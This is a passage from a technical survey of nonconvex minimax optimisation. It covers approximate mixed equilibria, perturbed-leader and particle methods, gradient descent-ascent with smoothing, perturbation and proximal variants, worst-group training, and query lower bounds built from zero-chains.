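Far fewer points will do if someone chooses them well. Jin and colleagues prove this by sampling. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, X and Y have diameter at most D, and Y has dimension n. Draw x₁, …, x_N independently from an optimal distribution μ\*. For a fixed y, the numbers f(x_i, y) lie in an interval of length LD. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded numbers, then gives

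P[(1/N) Σ f(x_i, y) ≥ F(μ\*, y) + ε/2] ≤ exp(−Nε²/(2L²D²)).

This covers one y, and the y-player has infinitely many. But for ε ≤ LD, some set of at most (9LD/ε)ⁿ points in Y comes within ε/(4L) of every y. Moving y that far changes the sample average and the true average by at most ε/4 each. If the sample is accurate to ε/2 at all the points of the set, it is therefore accurate to ε everywhere. The probability of a failure somewhere in the set is at most the number of points times the bound above, which is less than 1 when

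N > 2n(LD/ε)² log(9LD/ε).

So for at least one sample of this size, the uniform mixture over its points gives the x-player a loss at most ε higher than μ\* does. With LD = 1, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 9,000 points are enough.

The dimension in this bound is that of the opponent's strategy set, so increasing the dimension of X does not raise N. In a semi-concave game, n + 1 points give an exact optimum, whereas here the number of points grows as the error shrinks.

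The proof samples its points from μ\*, which nobody knows in advance. One can instead find the N points by minimising max_y (1/N) Σ f(x_i, y) over all of them at once, then solve the corresponding problem for the y-player. Jin and colleagues show that the two solutions together form an approximate mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium is small enough to store, but it is no easier to find, because each solution is the global solution of another minimax problem without convexity, with N times as many variables for the player who moves first.

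### What an oracle is worth in a finite game

In semi-concave games, an optimisation oracle for x was enough to find an equilibrium. When neither player has convexity, it is natural to assume an oracle for each player, but results from two lines of work seem to conflict on how much this helps.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied finite games with N options per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Their players can look up any payoff or get a best reply to any mixture, each in one unit of time. Without best replies, approximating an equilibrium to within a fixed error ε takes time proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. With them, Hazan and Koren's algorithm takes about √N/ε², and they proved that no algorithm can improve much on √N. This is often still too slow. If a strategy consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, √N is about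 10¹⁵.

The lower bound comes from a game built on a local search problem. The N options are the corners of a cube of dimension d = log₂ N. Each corner has a whole-number height, and only one corner, the summit, has no higher neighbour. Earlier work on local search had shown that deciding whether the summit's height is even or odd can take about 2^(d/2) = √N evaluations. In the game, each player picks a corner. If both pick the summit, the x-player loses ¼ if the summit's height is even and ¾ if it is odd. Otherwise, the x-player loses 0 if its corner is at least as high as the opponent's and 1 if it is lower. Both players choosing the summit is an equilibrium, so computing the game's value accurately reveals the parity of the summit's height.

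A best-reply oracle barely speeds this up. Against a mixture that leaves out the summit, any corner higher than every corner in the mixture is a best reply, and the highest corner in the mixture always has a neighbour that is higher still. The oracle can correctly return such a neighbour, which reveals no more than checking the adjacent corners would.

### Following a perturbed leader

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, reached a much more favourable result. For bounded Lipschitz games, their players find an ε-equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. Each player follows the leader after adding a random linear term:

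x_t = argmin_x [Σ_{s<t} f(x, y_s) − σ·x],

where every coordinate of σ comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η. The y-player does the same with the signs of f reversed. Some randomness is unavoidable, since Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, show that no deterministic rule has vanishing average regret on arbitrary nonconvex losses.

The extra term prevents the failure in the running example −(x − y)², where plain follow-the-leader did badly against a y-player that started at ½ and then alternated between −1 and 1. The sum S of past y's alternates between ½ and −½. Comparing the two endpoints shows that the perturbed leader is 1 whenever σ > 2S. This is certain when S = −½ and has probability e^(−η), close to 1, when S = ½. The x-player therefore stays at 1 in almost every round and averages about −2, which is as good as playing either endpoint in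 every round.

In one dimension the general proof is short. Suppose X is an interval of length D and the losses have slopes of at most G. Raising σ never moves the leader to the left. One more round of losses may do so, but raising σ by 2G makes up for it, because the added tilt is steeper than any slope in the new loss. Both x_t and x_{t+1} at σ + 2G are therefore at least as far to the right as both of them at σ. When η is small, shifting an exponential variable by 2G hardly changes its distribution, and from this Agarwal and colleagues deduce that the leader moves by at most 2ηGD per round on average. The one-round-of-foresight argument from semi-concave games then gives

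expected regret ≤ D/η + 2ηG²DT,

which equals 2√2·GD√T when η = 1/(G√(2T)). The first term is the cost of the perturbation and the second the cost of the movement.

In higher dimensions, Agarwal and colleagues needed on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. Suggala and Netrapalli reduced this to order d³/ε², for fixed G and D. They also allow an approximate oracle, but its error on the sum of all past losses must be of order ε, which is ε/T per past round. *Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) adds a guess of the next loss to this sum. For smooth f, this reaches an error of order 1/√T with T oracle calls in √T rounds, so a large cluster can make √T calls at once. None of these bounds is practical for a large network, because d³ is 10¹⁸ with a million parameters.

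Agarwal and colleagues explain that the two results differ because the oracles accept different queries. Their oracle accepts the linear term −σ·x, while Hazan and Koren's accepts only a mixture of the opponent's moves. The Lipschitz condition does not explain the difference, because Hazan and Koren also proved a lower bound of about 2^(d/2) for 1-Lipschitz losses on the cube [0, 1]^d, by interpolating between values at the corners.

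In the climbing game without a tilt, the oracle can return any corner above the mixture. Even a slight tilt requires it to return whichever of the sufficiently high corners lies farthest in the direction σ. Inspecting neighbours cannot generally identify that corner, so the lower-bound proof no longer applies.

Agarwal and colleagues consider this a modest extra demand, arguing that a linear term should not make a nonconvex function harder to minimise. In gradient-based training, the term only adds a constant vector to the gradient. But finding the global optimum still takes exponentially many function evaluations in the worst case, so if the players need only polynomially many oracle calls, the oracle must be making exponentially many evaluations.

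### Moving a cloud of strategies

In practice players have gradients instead of oracles. A particle method gives each player a cloud of candidate strategies and uses gradients to improve the cloud. Suppose the x-player puts weight a_i on the point x_i, and the y-player puts weight b_j on y_j. The basic update in Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, is

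a_i ← a_i exp(−η Σ_j b_j f(x_i, y_j)) / Z,  x_i ← x_i − s Σ_j b_j ∇_x f(x_i, y_j),

where η and s are step sizes and Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. Each point moves downhill against the opponent's current mixture, and points with low losses gain weight. The y-player's updates have plus signs. If the points cannot move, the initial cloud has to cover X as finely as a grid. If the weights cannot change, n equally weighted points cannot in general reproduce an equilibrium whose probabilities are not multiples of 1/n.

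This update has no convergence guarantee, and it did not always converge in Wang and Chizat's experiments. The problem is similar to that of GDA on xy. With the points fixed, the update is the multiplicative rule on a finite game, where the current weights never get closer to the equilibrium by the usual measure, even though their averages converge. Averaging whole mixtures over time would help, but could require storing T times as many points after T steps.

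Wang and Chizat instead use the gradients at the point where a step ends. On xy, such a step divides the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η². Finding the end point requires solving a small minimax problem at every step. A faster version approximates the end point with two gradient passes, much as extragradient does. For this version, they proved convergence only when each cloud has exactly as many points as the equilibrium uses.

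For the exact version, they proved that the duality gap after k steps is at most C(1 − κ)^k, under these assumptions:

- X and Y wrap around like a circle, so that they have no boundary, and f has Lipschitz second derivatives.
- The mixed equilibrium is unique and uses finitely many points.
- Those points are the only best replies to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and the expected payoff curves strictly around each of them, upward for x and downward for y.
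- The starting pair has a duality gap below some threshold r₀.

The game sin(x + y) is infinitely differentiable but violates the second and third assumptions. Any two opposite angles work as well as 0 and π. If the y-player chooses between them with equal probability, the expected value of the game is 0 for every x.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. With equal step sizes, the proof needs r₀ to be at most of order η^(17/4), and gives a κ of at most order η². At η = 0.1, ignoring constants, the gap must start below 0.00006 and then shrinks by one per cent per step. To start that close, Wang and Chizat suggest sampling many points, keeping them fixed and averaging the weights. In high dimensions this warm-up can need as many points as a grid. The theorem therefore describes how to refine a good approximate equilibrium quickly, but finding one still takes computation exponential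 in the dimension.

Another family of methods adds random noise to every move and studies the mean-field limit, in which the number of particles goes to infinity. The noise corresponds to an entropy term that rewards each player for spreading out, which makes the equilibrium unique but shifts it away from that of the original game. With this term, each player in sin(x + y), where x and y are angles on a circle, chooses its angle uniformly.

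Wang and Chizat review earlier convergence proofs. One requires one player to move infinitely more slowly than the other, and another requires a finite difference in speed. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) studies a version with averaging over time, for zero-sum games with several players. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves that the descent-ascent dynamics without averaging converge exponentially to the equilibrium when f is twice continuously differentiable, but again only from starting distributions close to it.

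### Letting one network stand in for a mixture

Practitioners usually train one generator against one discriminator, with no mixture on either side. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that this can work because a large network can contain a mixture of smaller ones.

The main example is the Wasserstein GAN, where the payoff is the discriminator's mean score on real samples minus its mean score on generated ones. This payoff is linear in the discriminator's score function and in the generated distribution, although it is not convex-concave in the network parameters. An approximate equilibrium exists if the players may average discriminators and mix generators. A sampling argument shows that about q/ε² component networks per player are enough when each network has q parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

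Placing K discriminators side by side and averaging their outputs gives a single, wider network. For generators, Gidel and colleagues let the random input select the component, as in the standard construction for mixtures of generators. Their input z is a single number, uniform on [0, 1], and they divide that interval into K parts, one for each component. A network of rectified linear units is continuous, so it cannot jump from one component to the next and instead changes between them along steep ramps. If the parameters may be as large as R, the resulting distribution differs from the true mixture by at most 1/R in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

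Holding q/ε² components of size q takes about q²/ε² parameters, so a network with p parameters can do it if q is about ε√p. Gidel and colleagues conclude that some pair of p-parameter networks is an approximate equilibrium against opponents of size q, with an error of ε plus a term of order 1/R. For p = 100 million and ε = 0.1, the opponents have about 1,000 parameters, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so a discriminator as large as the generator could still gain a great deal.

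The other assumptions leave a gap between the theorem and practice. The payoff must be linear in both models, which excludes the original GAN, whose logarithmic payoff is concave but not linear in the discriminator. The Wasserstein discriminator must also satisfy a Lipschitz constraint, and Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that the usual approximations of this constraint can be arbitrarily far from it. The construction for generators works only with a one-dimensional random input, and Gidel and colleagues call the extension to more dimensions possible but very challenging. The theorem proves that a suitable pair exists but gives no way to find it.

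Gidel and colleagues tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide equal armies among several battlefields and each field goes to whoever sends more troops. They used three battlefields, a smoothed payoff and small networks with 16-dimensional random inputs, which the theorem does not cover. Over 40 runs of gradient descent-ascent, the amount a best reply could win fell during training. The networks learned to avoid even splits and all-in attacks on a single field, both of which are easy to exploit. The test allowed any division of troops as a reply, a stronger class of opponents than the theorem's small networks. But the researchers searched for the best reply by gradient ascent against 5,000 sampled strategies, so they may have missed better replies.

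## Local solutions when only the maximising player is concave

An algorithm with gradients but no oracle cannot be expected to find an equilibrium in every semi-concave game, because these games include f(x, y) = g(x), where finding an equilibrium requires minimising a possibly nonconvex g globally. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that minimising the value function Φ is NP-hard in general.

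For ordinary minimisation, the usual substitute for a global minimum is a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. Gradient descent with step size 1/L lowers an L-smooth function g by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L) per step. If g starts Δ above its minimum, at least one of the first 2LΔ/ε² iterates therefore has gradient norm at most ε, however many dimensions x has. To get a similar guarantee for games, we need to define stationarity for Φ, which may not be differentiable.

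Below, f is L-smooth and concave in y, Y is convex and compact with diameter D, and Δ is the difference between Φ at the starting point and its lowest value.

### How smooth the value function is

The best case is strong concavity. A function is μ-strongly concave in y if it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least (μ/2)‖y′ − y‖². The y-player then has a single best reply ŷ(x), and this reply moves at most κ = L/μ times as far as x does. The reason is that moving x by a distance d changes the gradient in y by at most Ld, and a displacement of Ld/μ in y is enough to cancel that change. The number κ is the condition number. The value function is differentiable, with

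∇Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, ŷ(x)),

and its gradient changes by at most L(1 + κ) per unit of distance, where L comes from the movement of x and κL from the movement of the reply.

Without strong concavity, several replies may be equally good, and as Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out, Φ need not be differentiable there. Take

f(x, y) = y(x² − 1), with x in [−2, 2] and y in [−1, 1].

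The y-player picks y = 1 if |x| > 1 and y = −1 if |x| < 1, so Φ(x) = |x² − 1|. At x = 1 and x = −1, every y is equally good, and Φ has a kink.

Such kinks can only point downwards, like the one in |x|. Since f is L-smooth, its curvature in x is never below −L, so f(x, y) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex in x for every y. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex too. A function with this property is called L-weakly convex. In the example, adding x² is enough to give a convex function, because |x² − 1| + x² = max(2x² − 1, 1).

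### Two kinds of stationary point

Lin and colleagues explain why it is too strict to call x nearly stationary only if Φ has a slope of at most ε there. For Φ(x) = |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so for any ε below 1, no point other than the exact minimum qualifies, however close it is.

The standard remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of Φ:

M(x) = min_w [Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖²].

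The quadratic term has curvature 2L, more than enough to outweigh the negative curvature of Φ, so the minimum is at a single point x̂, the proximal point of x. The envelope is differentiable, with ∇M(x) = 2L(x − x̂). Setting the slope of the bracket to zero shows that the same vector is also a slope of Φ at x̂. A point x is ε-optimisation-stationary if

‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε.

This means that Φ has a slope of at most ε at some point x̂ within a distance of ε/(2L) of x. For Φ(x) = |x|, every x with |x| ≤ ε/(2L) qualifies.

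The other notion looks at both players. If neither has constraints, a pair (x, y) is ε-game-stationary when both partial gradients have norm at most ε. With constraints, the part of a gradient that pushes a player out of its set should not count. Let N_X(x) be the set of vectors v with v·(x′ − x) ≤ 0 for every x′ in X, and define N_Y(y) in the same way. The condition becomes

dist(0, ∇_x f(x, y) + N_X(x)) ≤ ε and dist(0, −∇_y f(x, y) + N_Y(y)) ≤ ε.

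Under the second inequality, the y-player can still gain at most εD by deviating, as in a convex-concave game. The first inequality guarantees only that small moves of x bring little improvement while y stays fixed.

Optimisation stationarity is the stronger notion. Lin and colleagues showed that an ε-optimisation-stationary x can be turned into a pair that is game-stationary to order ε, with about 1/ε² more queries. To get an ε-optimisation-stationary x from a game-stationary pair, they needed the pair to be game-stationary to order ε². A small game shows why. Let f(x, y) = y(0.0001 − 0.01x) with y in [0, 1], and take L = 1. At (0, 0) the gradient in x is zero and the gradient in y is 0.0001, so the pair is 0.0001-game-stationary. But the best reply to x = 0 is y = 1, and against that reply Φ has slope −0.01. The proximal point is x̂ = 0.005, so the envelope's gradient has norm 0.01, the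 square root of 0.0001. The y-player gains only 0.0001 by switching to its best reply, but the switch changes the direction in which x should move.

### Stationary points can be bad

In the game y(x² − 1), the pair (0, −1) is exactly game-stationary. The gradient in x is 2xy = 0. The gradient in y is −1, so the y-player could gain only by lowering y, which is already at its lower limit. The point x = 0 is also optimisation-stationary. But Φ(0) = 1 is a local maximum of Φ, so x = 0 is the worst choice in its neighbourhood. With y fixed at −1, the x-player could lower f from 1 to −3 by moving to either end of its interval. The game has pure equilibria at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both with value 0.

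Both definitions use only first derivatives, so they cannot distinguish these cases. In this game, GDA would usually escape the bad pair. Near that pair, y stays at −1, so each step multiplies x by 1 + 2η, and x moves away from 0 unless it starts there. The convergence theorems below do not guarantee such an escape in general.

Returning a single x can also be worse than choosing x at random. In the running example, −(x − y)², every x is stationary and minimises Φ, so minimising Φ more accurately cannot help. Tossing a coin between the endpoints, however, lowers the worst-case expected value by 1.

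### Slowing down the minimising player

The obvious way to minimise Φ is to follow ∇_x f(x, y), but this gives a slope of Φ only if y is a best reply. One solution is to maximise over y almost completely before each step in x, and Jin and colleagues analysed a nested method of this kind. Lin and colleagues showed that GDA can do without the inner loop if x moves much more slowly than y:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_x ∇_x f(x_t, y_t),  y_{t+1} = P_Y(y_t + η_y ∇_y f(x_t, y_t)),  with η_x much smaller than η_y.

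Here x is unconstrained and P_Y moves a point to the nearest one in Y.

If f is strongly concave in y, a rough calculation gives the right ratio of step sizes. With η_y = 1/L, each ascent step reduces the distance between y and the best reply to x by a fraction of about 1/(2κ). Each step in x moves that best reply by up to about κη_x‖∇Φ‖. The two effects balance when y is about 2κ²η_x‖∇Φ‖ from the best reply, and the resulting error in the x gradient is at most L times that distance. If η_x is a small multiple of 1/(κ²L), this error is a small fraction of ‖∇Φ‖, and x still moves downhill on Φ. The method then needs on the order of κ²LΔ/ε² queries, plus κL²D²/ε² to make up for a poor starting y.

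When f is merely concave, the best reply can jump from one end of Y to the other after a tiny change in x, so the distance to it is useless as a measure of error. Lin and colleagues use the shortfall Φ(x_t) − f(x_t, y_t) instead, which has to be of order ε²/L. On a fixed concave function, gradient ascent achieves this in about L²D²/ε² steps. If the gradient in x never exceeds G, then Φ changes by at most η_xG² per step. For Φ to change by no more than ε²/L over that many steps, η_x must be of order

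ε⁴/(L³D²G²).

Descending with such small steps takes on the order of L³D²G²Δ/ε⁶ queries. If all the constants equal 1 and ε = 0.1, x moves ten thousand times more slowly than y and the bound is 10⁶ queries. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 10¹² queries.

For example, in the game f(x, y) = xy with y confined to [−1, 1], the slow player is x and Φ(x) = |x|. GDA still circles the origin, but on a flat ellipse. y swings between −1 and 1, while x stays within about √(η_x/η_y) of 0, which is about 0.01 when the ratio is 1 to 10,000. So x is always nearly stationary, although y never settles. Lin and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers only x, and only an iterate drawn at random from the run, not necessarily the last one. To find an equilibrium of a convex-concave game, they suggest running the method twice, the second time with y as the slow player.

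They also tested GDA on a form of adversarial training in which the attacker pays a penalty proportional to the squared size of each perturbation. A large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem strongly concave. On three image datasets, GDA with step sizes of 0.00005 for the network and 0.001 for the perturbations gave better test accuracy for the same training time than a nested method with 20 ascent steps per network update.

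### Perturbing y and smoothing x

Two devices speed up GDA, and Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, worked out what each contributes.

Dual perturbation subtracts (r/2)‖y‖² from f, which makes the game r-strongly concave in y. When f is xy and its maximum over y is |x|, the perturbation replaces the kink at 0 with the parabola x²/(2r). A smaller r distorts the game less but makes the parabola steeper. If Y contains the origin, the gradient in y changes by at most rD, so an r of about ε/D is small enough for finding a game-stationary pair. The condition number κ is then LD/ε, so the bound κ²LΔ/ε² becomes L³D²Δ/ε⁴, which improves on 1/ε⁶.

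The improvement disappears for optimisation stationarity. Perturbation lowers Φ by up to rD²/2, which can change the gradient of the Moreau envelope by as much as D√(2Lr). Keeping that change below ε requires r of order ε²/(LD²), and the same substitution then gives a bound of order L⁵D⁴Δ/ε⁶. Li and colleagues constructed games on which perturbed GDA is this slow, so a better proof would not give a faster rate.

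Smoothing changes the x-player's problem instead. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, add a quadratic term that ties x to a slowly moving centre z:

K(x, z; y) = f(x, y) + (p/2)‖x − z‖².

Their theorem takes p > 3L, which makes K strongly convex in x. Each round has three steps:

1. Move x one gradient step down K.
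2. Move y one gradient step up K, using the new x.
3. Move the centre a fraction β of the way towards x, so that z becomes z + β(x − z).

With β = 1 the centre always coincides with x and the method is ordinary GDA.

On xy, the added term damps the oscillation. While z is fixed and close to 0, the gradient in x is y + p(x − z) and the gradient in y is x, so small steps converge to x = 0 and y = pz instead of circling. The centre z then moves towards 0, and y follows. With smoothing, both players converge, whereas updating x slowly only keeps the oscillation bounded.

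Zhang and colleagues proved that smoothed GDA finds an ε-game-stationary pair within order 1/ε⁴ iterations when β is of order ε². Later work, which Li and colleagues review, extended this rate to optimisation stationarity. Li and colleagues then combined the two devices in a method that needs order 1/ε³ iterations for game stationarity, fewer than with either device alone, but still needs order 1/ε⁴ for optimisation stationarity.

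### Solving a sequence of convex-concave games

Proximal-point methods take the same quadratic term further and solve the resulting game before moving the centre. From a centre x_k, the next one is

x_{k+1} ≈ argmin_x max_y [f(x, y) + L‖x − x_k‖²].

The bracket is strongly convex in x and concave in y, so algorithms for convex-concave games apply. The exact solution is the proximal point of x_k, which makes each round a gradient step of size 1/(2L) on the Moreau envelope.

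The number of rounds is easy to bound. Since x_{k+1} does at least as well as staying at x_k,

Φ(x_{k+1}) + L‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖² ≤ Φ(x_k).

As long as x_k is not ε-optimisation-stationary, each step moves a distance of more than ε/(2L) and lowers Φ by more than ε²/(4L), so there can be at most 4LΔ/ε² such steps.

*Prox-DIAG*, the method of *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* (2019), solves each of these games to an accuracy of order ε². An accelerated solver, which uses momentum from earlier steps, can do this in about LD/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives a total of about L²DΔ/ε³ queries, compared with order 1/ε⁶ for slow-x GDA. However, the method requires nested loops, and the user must set the accuracy of the inner loops in advance.

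Adding dual perturbation makes every subproblem strongly convex in x and r-strongly concave in y. An accelerated solver then needs about √(L/r) queries to reduce its error by a fixed factor, so the total is roughly

(LΔ/ε²) · √(L/r).

Optimisation stationarity requires r of order ε²/(LD²), so the total is again L²DΔ/ε³. Game stationarity allows a larger r, of order ε/D, which reduces the total to L^{3/2}D^{1/2}Δ/ε^{5/2}. Proximal methods from 2020 and 2021 already achieved both rates up to a factor of log²(1/ε), and Li and colleagues reduced that factor to log(1/ε).

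### Tracked-FOAM and the single-loop methods of 2026

The remaining logarithm came from solving each subproblem to an accuracy that depends on ε. Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, removed it with an algorithm called Tracked-FOAM. FOAM is an existing accelerated solver for games that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, and it keeps a slow and a fast copy of its variables. Unlike earlier methods, Tracked-FOAM carries a bound on the error of this whole state from one subproblem to the next.

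Tracked-FOAM starts with strong perturbation and weakens it in stages, reusing the solver's variables, until r is within a factor of 4 of its target. This warm start also provides a number B that bounds the solver's error. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Read off an approximate proximal point from the solver and let d be the step from the old centre to this point.
2. Stop if L‖d‖² + B ≤ ε²/(64L).
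3. Otherwise, make the new point the centre and shift the solver's variables to match.
4. Run FOAM just long enough to divide its error by 400.
5. Replace B with (2B + 24L‖d‖²)/400.

The last formula holds because moving the centre by d raises the solver's error to at most 2B + 24L‖d‖², and the solver then reduces that error by a factor of 400. B can be computed with arithmetic alone, unlike the true error, which depends on the unknown solution. A longer step makes the next subproblem harder, but it also lowers the value function more, and Pan and colleagues prove that this progress outweighs the added error. The inner solver therefore never has to reach an accuracy that depends on ε.

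For optimisation stationarity, the algorithm returns the current centre. For game stationarity, it takes one more approximate proximal step, which uses a constant number of queries and produces a suitable pair (x, y). The query counts are the two totals above without the logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds show that they are optimal.

*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) reaches the same leading rates without an inner solver. Each iteration takes one extragradient step on the perturbed and smoothed game, with a momentum term for y, and then moves the centre a small fraction of the way towards the new x.

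The method applies momentum only to y because the quadratic term gives the x-player's problem a curvature of at least L, while the y-player's may be as small as r. It reuses gradients, so each iteration makes two new queries. If the solution lies on an edge of Y, the gradient there may still be large, and momentum built from it would keep pushing y against the edge. The method therefore subtracts the outward part, which it gets from the projection that returns y to Y.

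For game stationarity, Zhang, Xu and So's algorithm returns the pair with the smallest residual, which it can compute as it runs. Its guarantee for optimisation stationarity is weaker than Tracked-FOAM's, because it covers a randomly chosen centre and bounds only the average of ‖∇M‖². If f is strongly concave in y, the leading term in the complexity is √κ·LΔ/ε² for both kinds of stationarity, compared with κ²LΔ/ε² for slow-x GDA.

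The following table shows how the cost grows as ε shrinks, with the other constants fixed and logarithms left out.

| Method | Optimisation-stationary | Game-stationary |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with slow x | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ |
| GDA with dual perturbation | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed GDA | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed GDA with dual perturbation | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Proximal-point methods with accelerated solvers | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^{2.5} |
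| Tracked-FOAM and the single-loop method of Zhang, Xu and So | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^{2.5} |

All these figures assume exact gradients, but neural networks usually train on gradients estimated from small random batches. With these estimates, Lin and colleagues' bound for GDA with slow x rises to 1/ε⁸, and the best rate for optimisation stationarity that Wu and colleagues report is 1/ε⁶. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) adapts the single-loop approach to estimated gradients, with guarantees for both notions of stationarity.

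### Training on the worst group

Few objectives in deep learning are concave for one player, but the following one is, for networks of any depth. Suppose that the training data fall into m groups, such as patients from m hospitals, and let f_i(x) be the average loss of a network with weights x on group i. Ordinary training minimises the average over all the data, which can leave a small group with a high loss. To minimise the loss of the worst group instead, let the y-player choose nonnegative weights that sum to 1:

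f(x, y) = Σ y_i f_i(x),  Φ(x) = max_i f_i(x).

For a fixed network, the losses f_i(x) are m numbers, so f is linear in y however complicated the network is. The y-player therefore does best by putting all its weight on a group with the highest loss. If no weight may exceed 1/k, Φ becomes the average of the k highest losses. Zhang and colleagues list fairness between categories of people and robustness to several versions of the data among the uses of this formulation.

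A model with a single parameter shows how GDA changes the weights. Let group A contain 90 per cent of the data and have loss x², and let group B contain the rest and have loss (x − 1)². Ordinary training gives x = 0.1, where the losses are 0.01 and 0.81. Suppose GDA starts from this x with the weights y = (0.9, 0.1). The gradient in y is the pair of losses, so a step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.905, 0.505), and moving to the nearest pair that sums to 1 gives (0.7, 0.3). The best x for these weights is 0.3, so x begins to rise. The equilibrium is at x = 0.5 with equal weights, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

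In that example, both losses are convex and the balance is an equilibrium. For a deep network, a game-stationary pair guarantees less. If the pair is exact, only groups that tie for the highest loss have positive weight, and Σ y_i ∇f_i(x) = 0. No small change to the network can then reduce the losses of all the weighted groups at a first-order rate, because the weighted sum of those rates is zero. A very different network might still be better for every group. Chen and colleagues' global guarantee for the same objective needs an oracle and a mixture of networks.

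Zhang and colleagues also proved a faster rate for this objective. Smoothed GDA needs order 1/ε² iterations if the iterates stay bounded and if, at every stationary pair, each group that ties for the highest loss has positive weight. Minimising a single smooth function has the same dependence on ε. Ties cause the kinks in Φ, and the weight condition rules out borderline cases in which a group is about to join or leave the set of worst groups.

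Linearity in y doesn't guarantee smoothness, which the theorems also assume. Networks built from rectified linear units have kinks. The gradients of deep networks with smooth activations may change at an unbounded rate as the weights grow, in which case the theorems apply only on a bounded region, where L may be very large.

In adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues set it up, the loss is not concave in the perturbations, so the game is outside this class. If the attacker instead chooses weights y over a fixed list of m perturbed versions of the data, the loss is linear in y and therefore concave. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, but such a classifier has a guarantee only against the perturbations on the list.

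## The fewest queries any method needs with one concave player

Tracked-FOAM needs on the order of 1/ε³ queries to find an optimisation-stationary point and 1/ε^{2.5} to find a game-stationary pair. A proof that no method can do better has to cover every possible method, including those not yet invented. The usual approach is to construct a game whose solution lies at the end of a long chain of coordinates, and to show that each query can reveal only the next coordinate.

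### Zero-chains

Suppose first that there is no y-player and the task is to minimise g(x). The function g is a zero-chain if, whenever only the first i coordinates of x are nonzero, only the first i + 1 entries of the gradient can be nonzero. A method is zero-respecting if it starts at the origin and leaves each coordinate at zero until some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. Gradient descent, extragradient and their versions with momentum are all zero-respecting. On a zero-chain with T coordinates, such a method still has x_T = 0 after T − 1 queries. If the gradient has norm larger than ε wherever x_T = 0, the method needs at least T queries to find a point where the norm is at most ε.

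Yair Carmon and colleagues built a chain like this in 2020, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) reuses it. A coordinate affects the next one only after its absolute value exceeds ½. The smoothness constant does not depend on the chain's length T, the initial gap grows in proportion to T, and the gradient norm exceeds 1 wherever the last coordinate is zero. After rescaling to smoothness L and gradient norm ε, each link takes up on the order of ε²/L of the initial gap Δ, so the chain can have on the order of LΔ/ε² links. Gradient descent needs at most 2LΔ/ε² queries, so no zero-respecting method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

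### A chain through the other player's coordinates

In a minimax game, coordinates of y can separate one coordinate of x from the next. Here is a small version of the block that Wu and colleagues use, with four coordinates of y between two coordinates of x, called a and b:

f = ½ay₁ − ⅛y₁² − ½(y₁ − y₂)² − ½(y₂ − y₃)² − ½(y₃ − y₄)² − ¼by₄ − (3/32)b².

This is concave in y. Suppose a method has reached a = 1 and every other coordinate is still 0. The gradient in y is then (½, 0, 0, 0) and the derivative in b is 0, so the only new coordinate the method can move is y₁. Once y₁ is nonzero, the next three queries give nonzero derivatives in y₂, y₃ and y₄, one per query. The derivative in b, which is −¼y₄ − (3/16)b, stays 0 until y₄ is nonzero. The method therefore takes five queries to get from a to b.

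The value function has no such delay. Maximising over y gives

Φ = ½(a − b/2)²,

whose derivative in b is −½ at a = 1, b = 0. A single gradient of Φ would have revealed b, but the method can query only f.

Wu and colleagues scale the block so that Φ stays the same for any number N of y-coordinates, but the best reply grows with N. At a = 1 and b = 0, every coordinate of the best reply equals √N, so the reply has Euclidean length N. With four coordinates, the reply is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has length 4.

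### How long the chain can be

With exact gradients, each lower bound below is the number of links in x times the length of the block of y-coordinates that the method has to cross at each link. The initial gap allows about LΔ/ε² links, as in ordinary minimisation. The three cases differ in how long the block can be.

**Strongly concave games.** If f is μ-strongly concave in y, the effect of a on the best reply fades along the block, by a constant factor about every √κ coordinates, where κ = L/μ. In a much longer block, a would hardly affect b at all. This gives

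√κ · LΔ/ε²,

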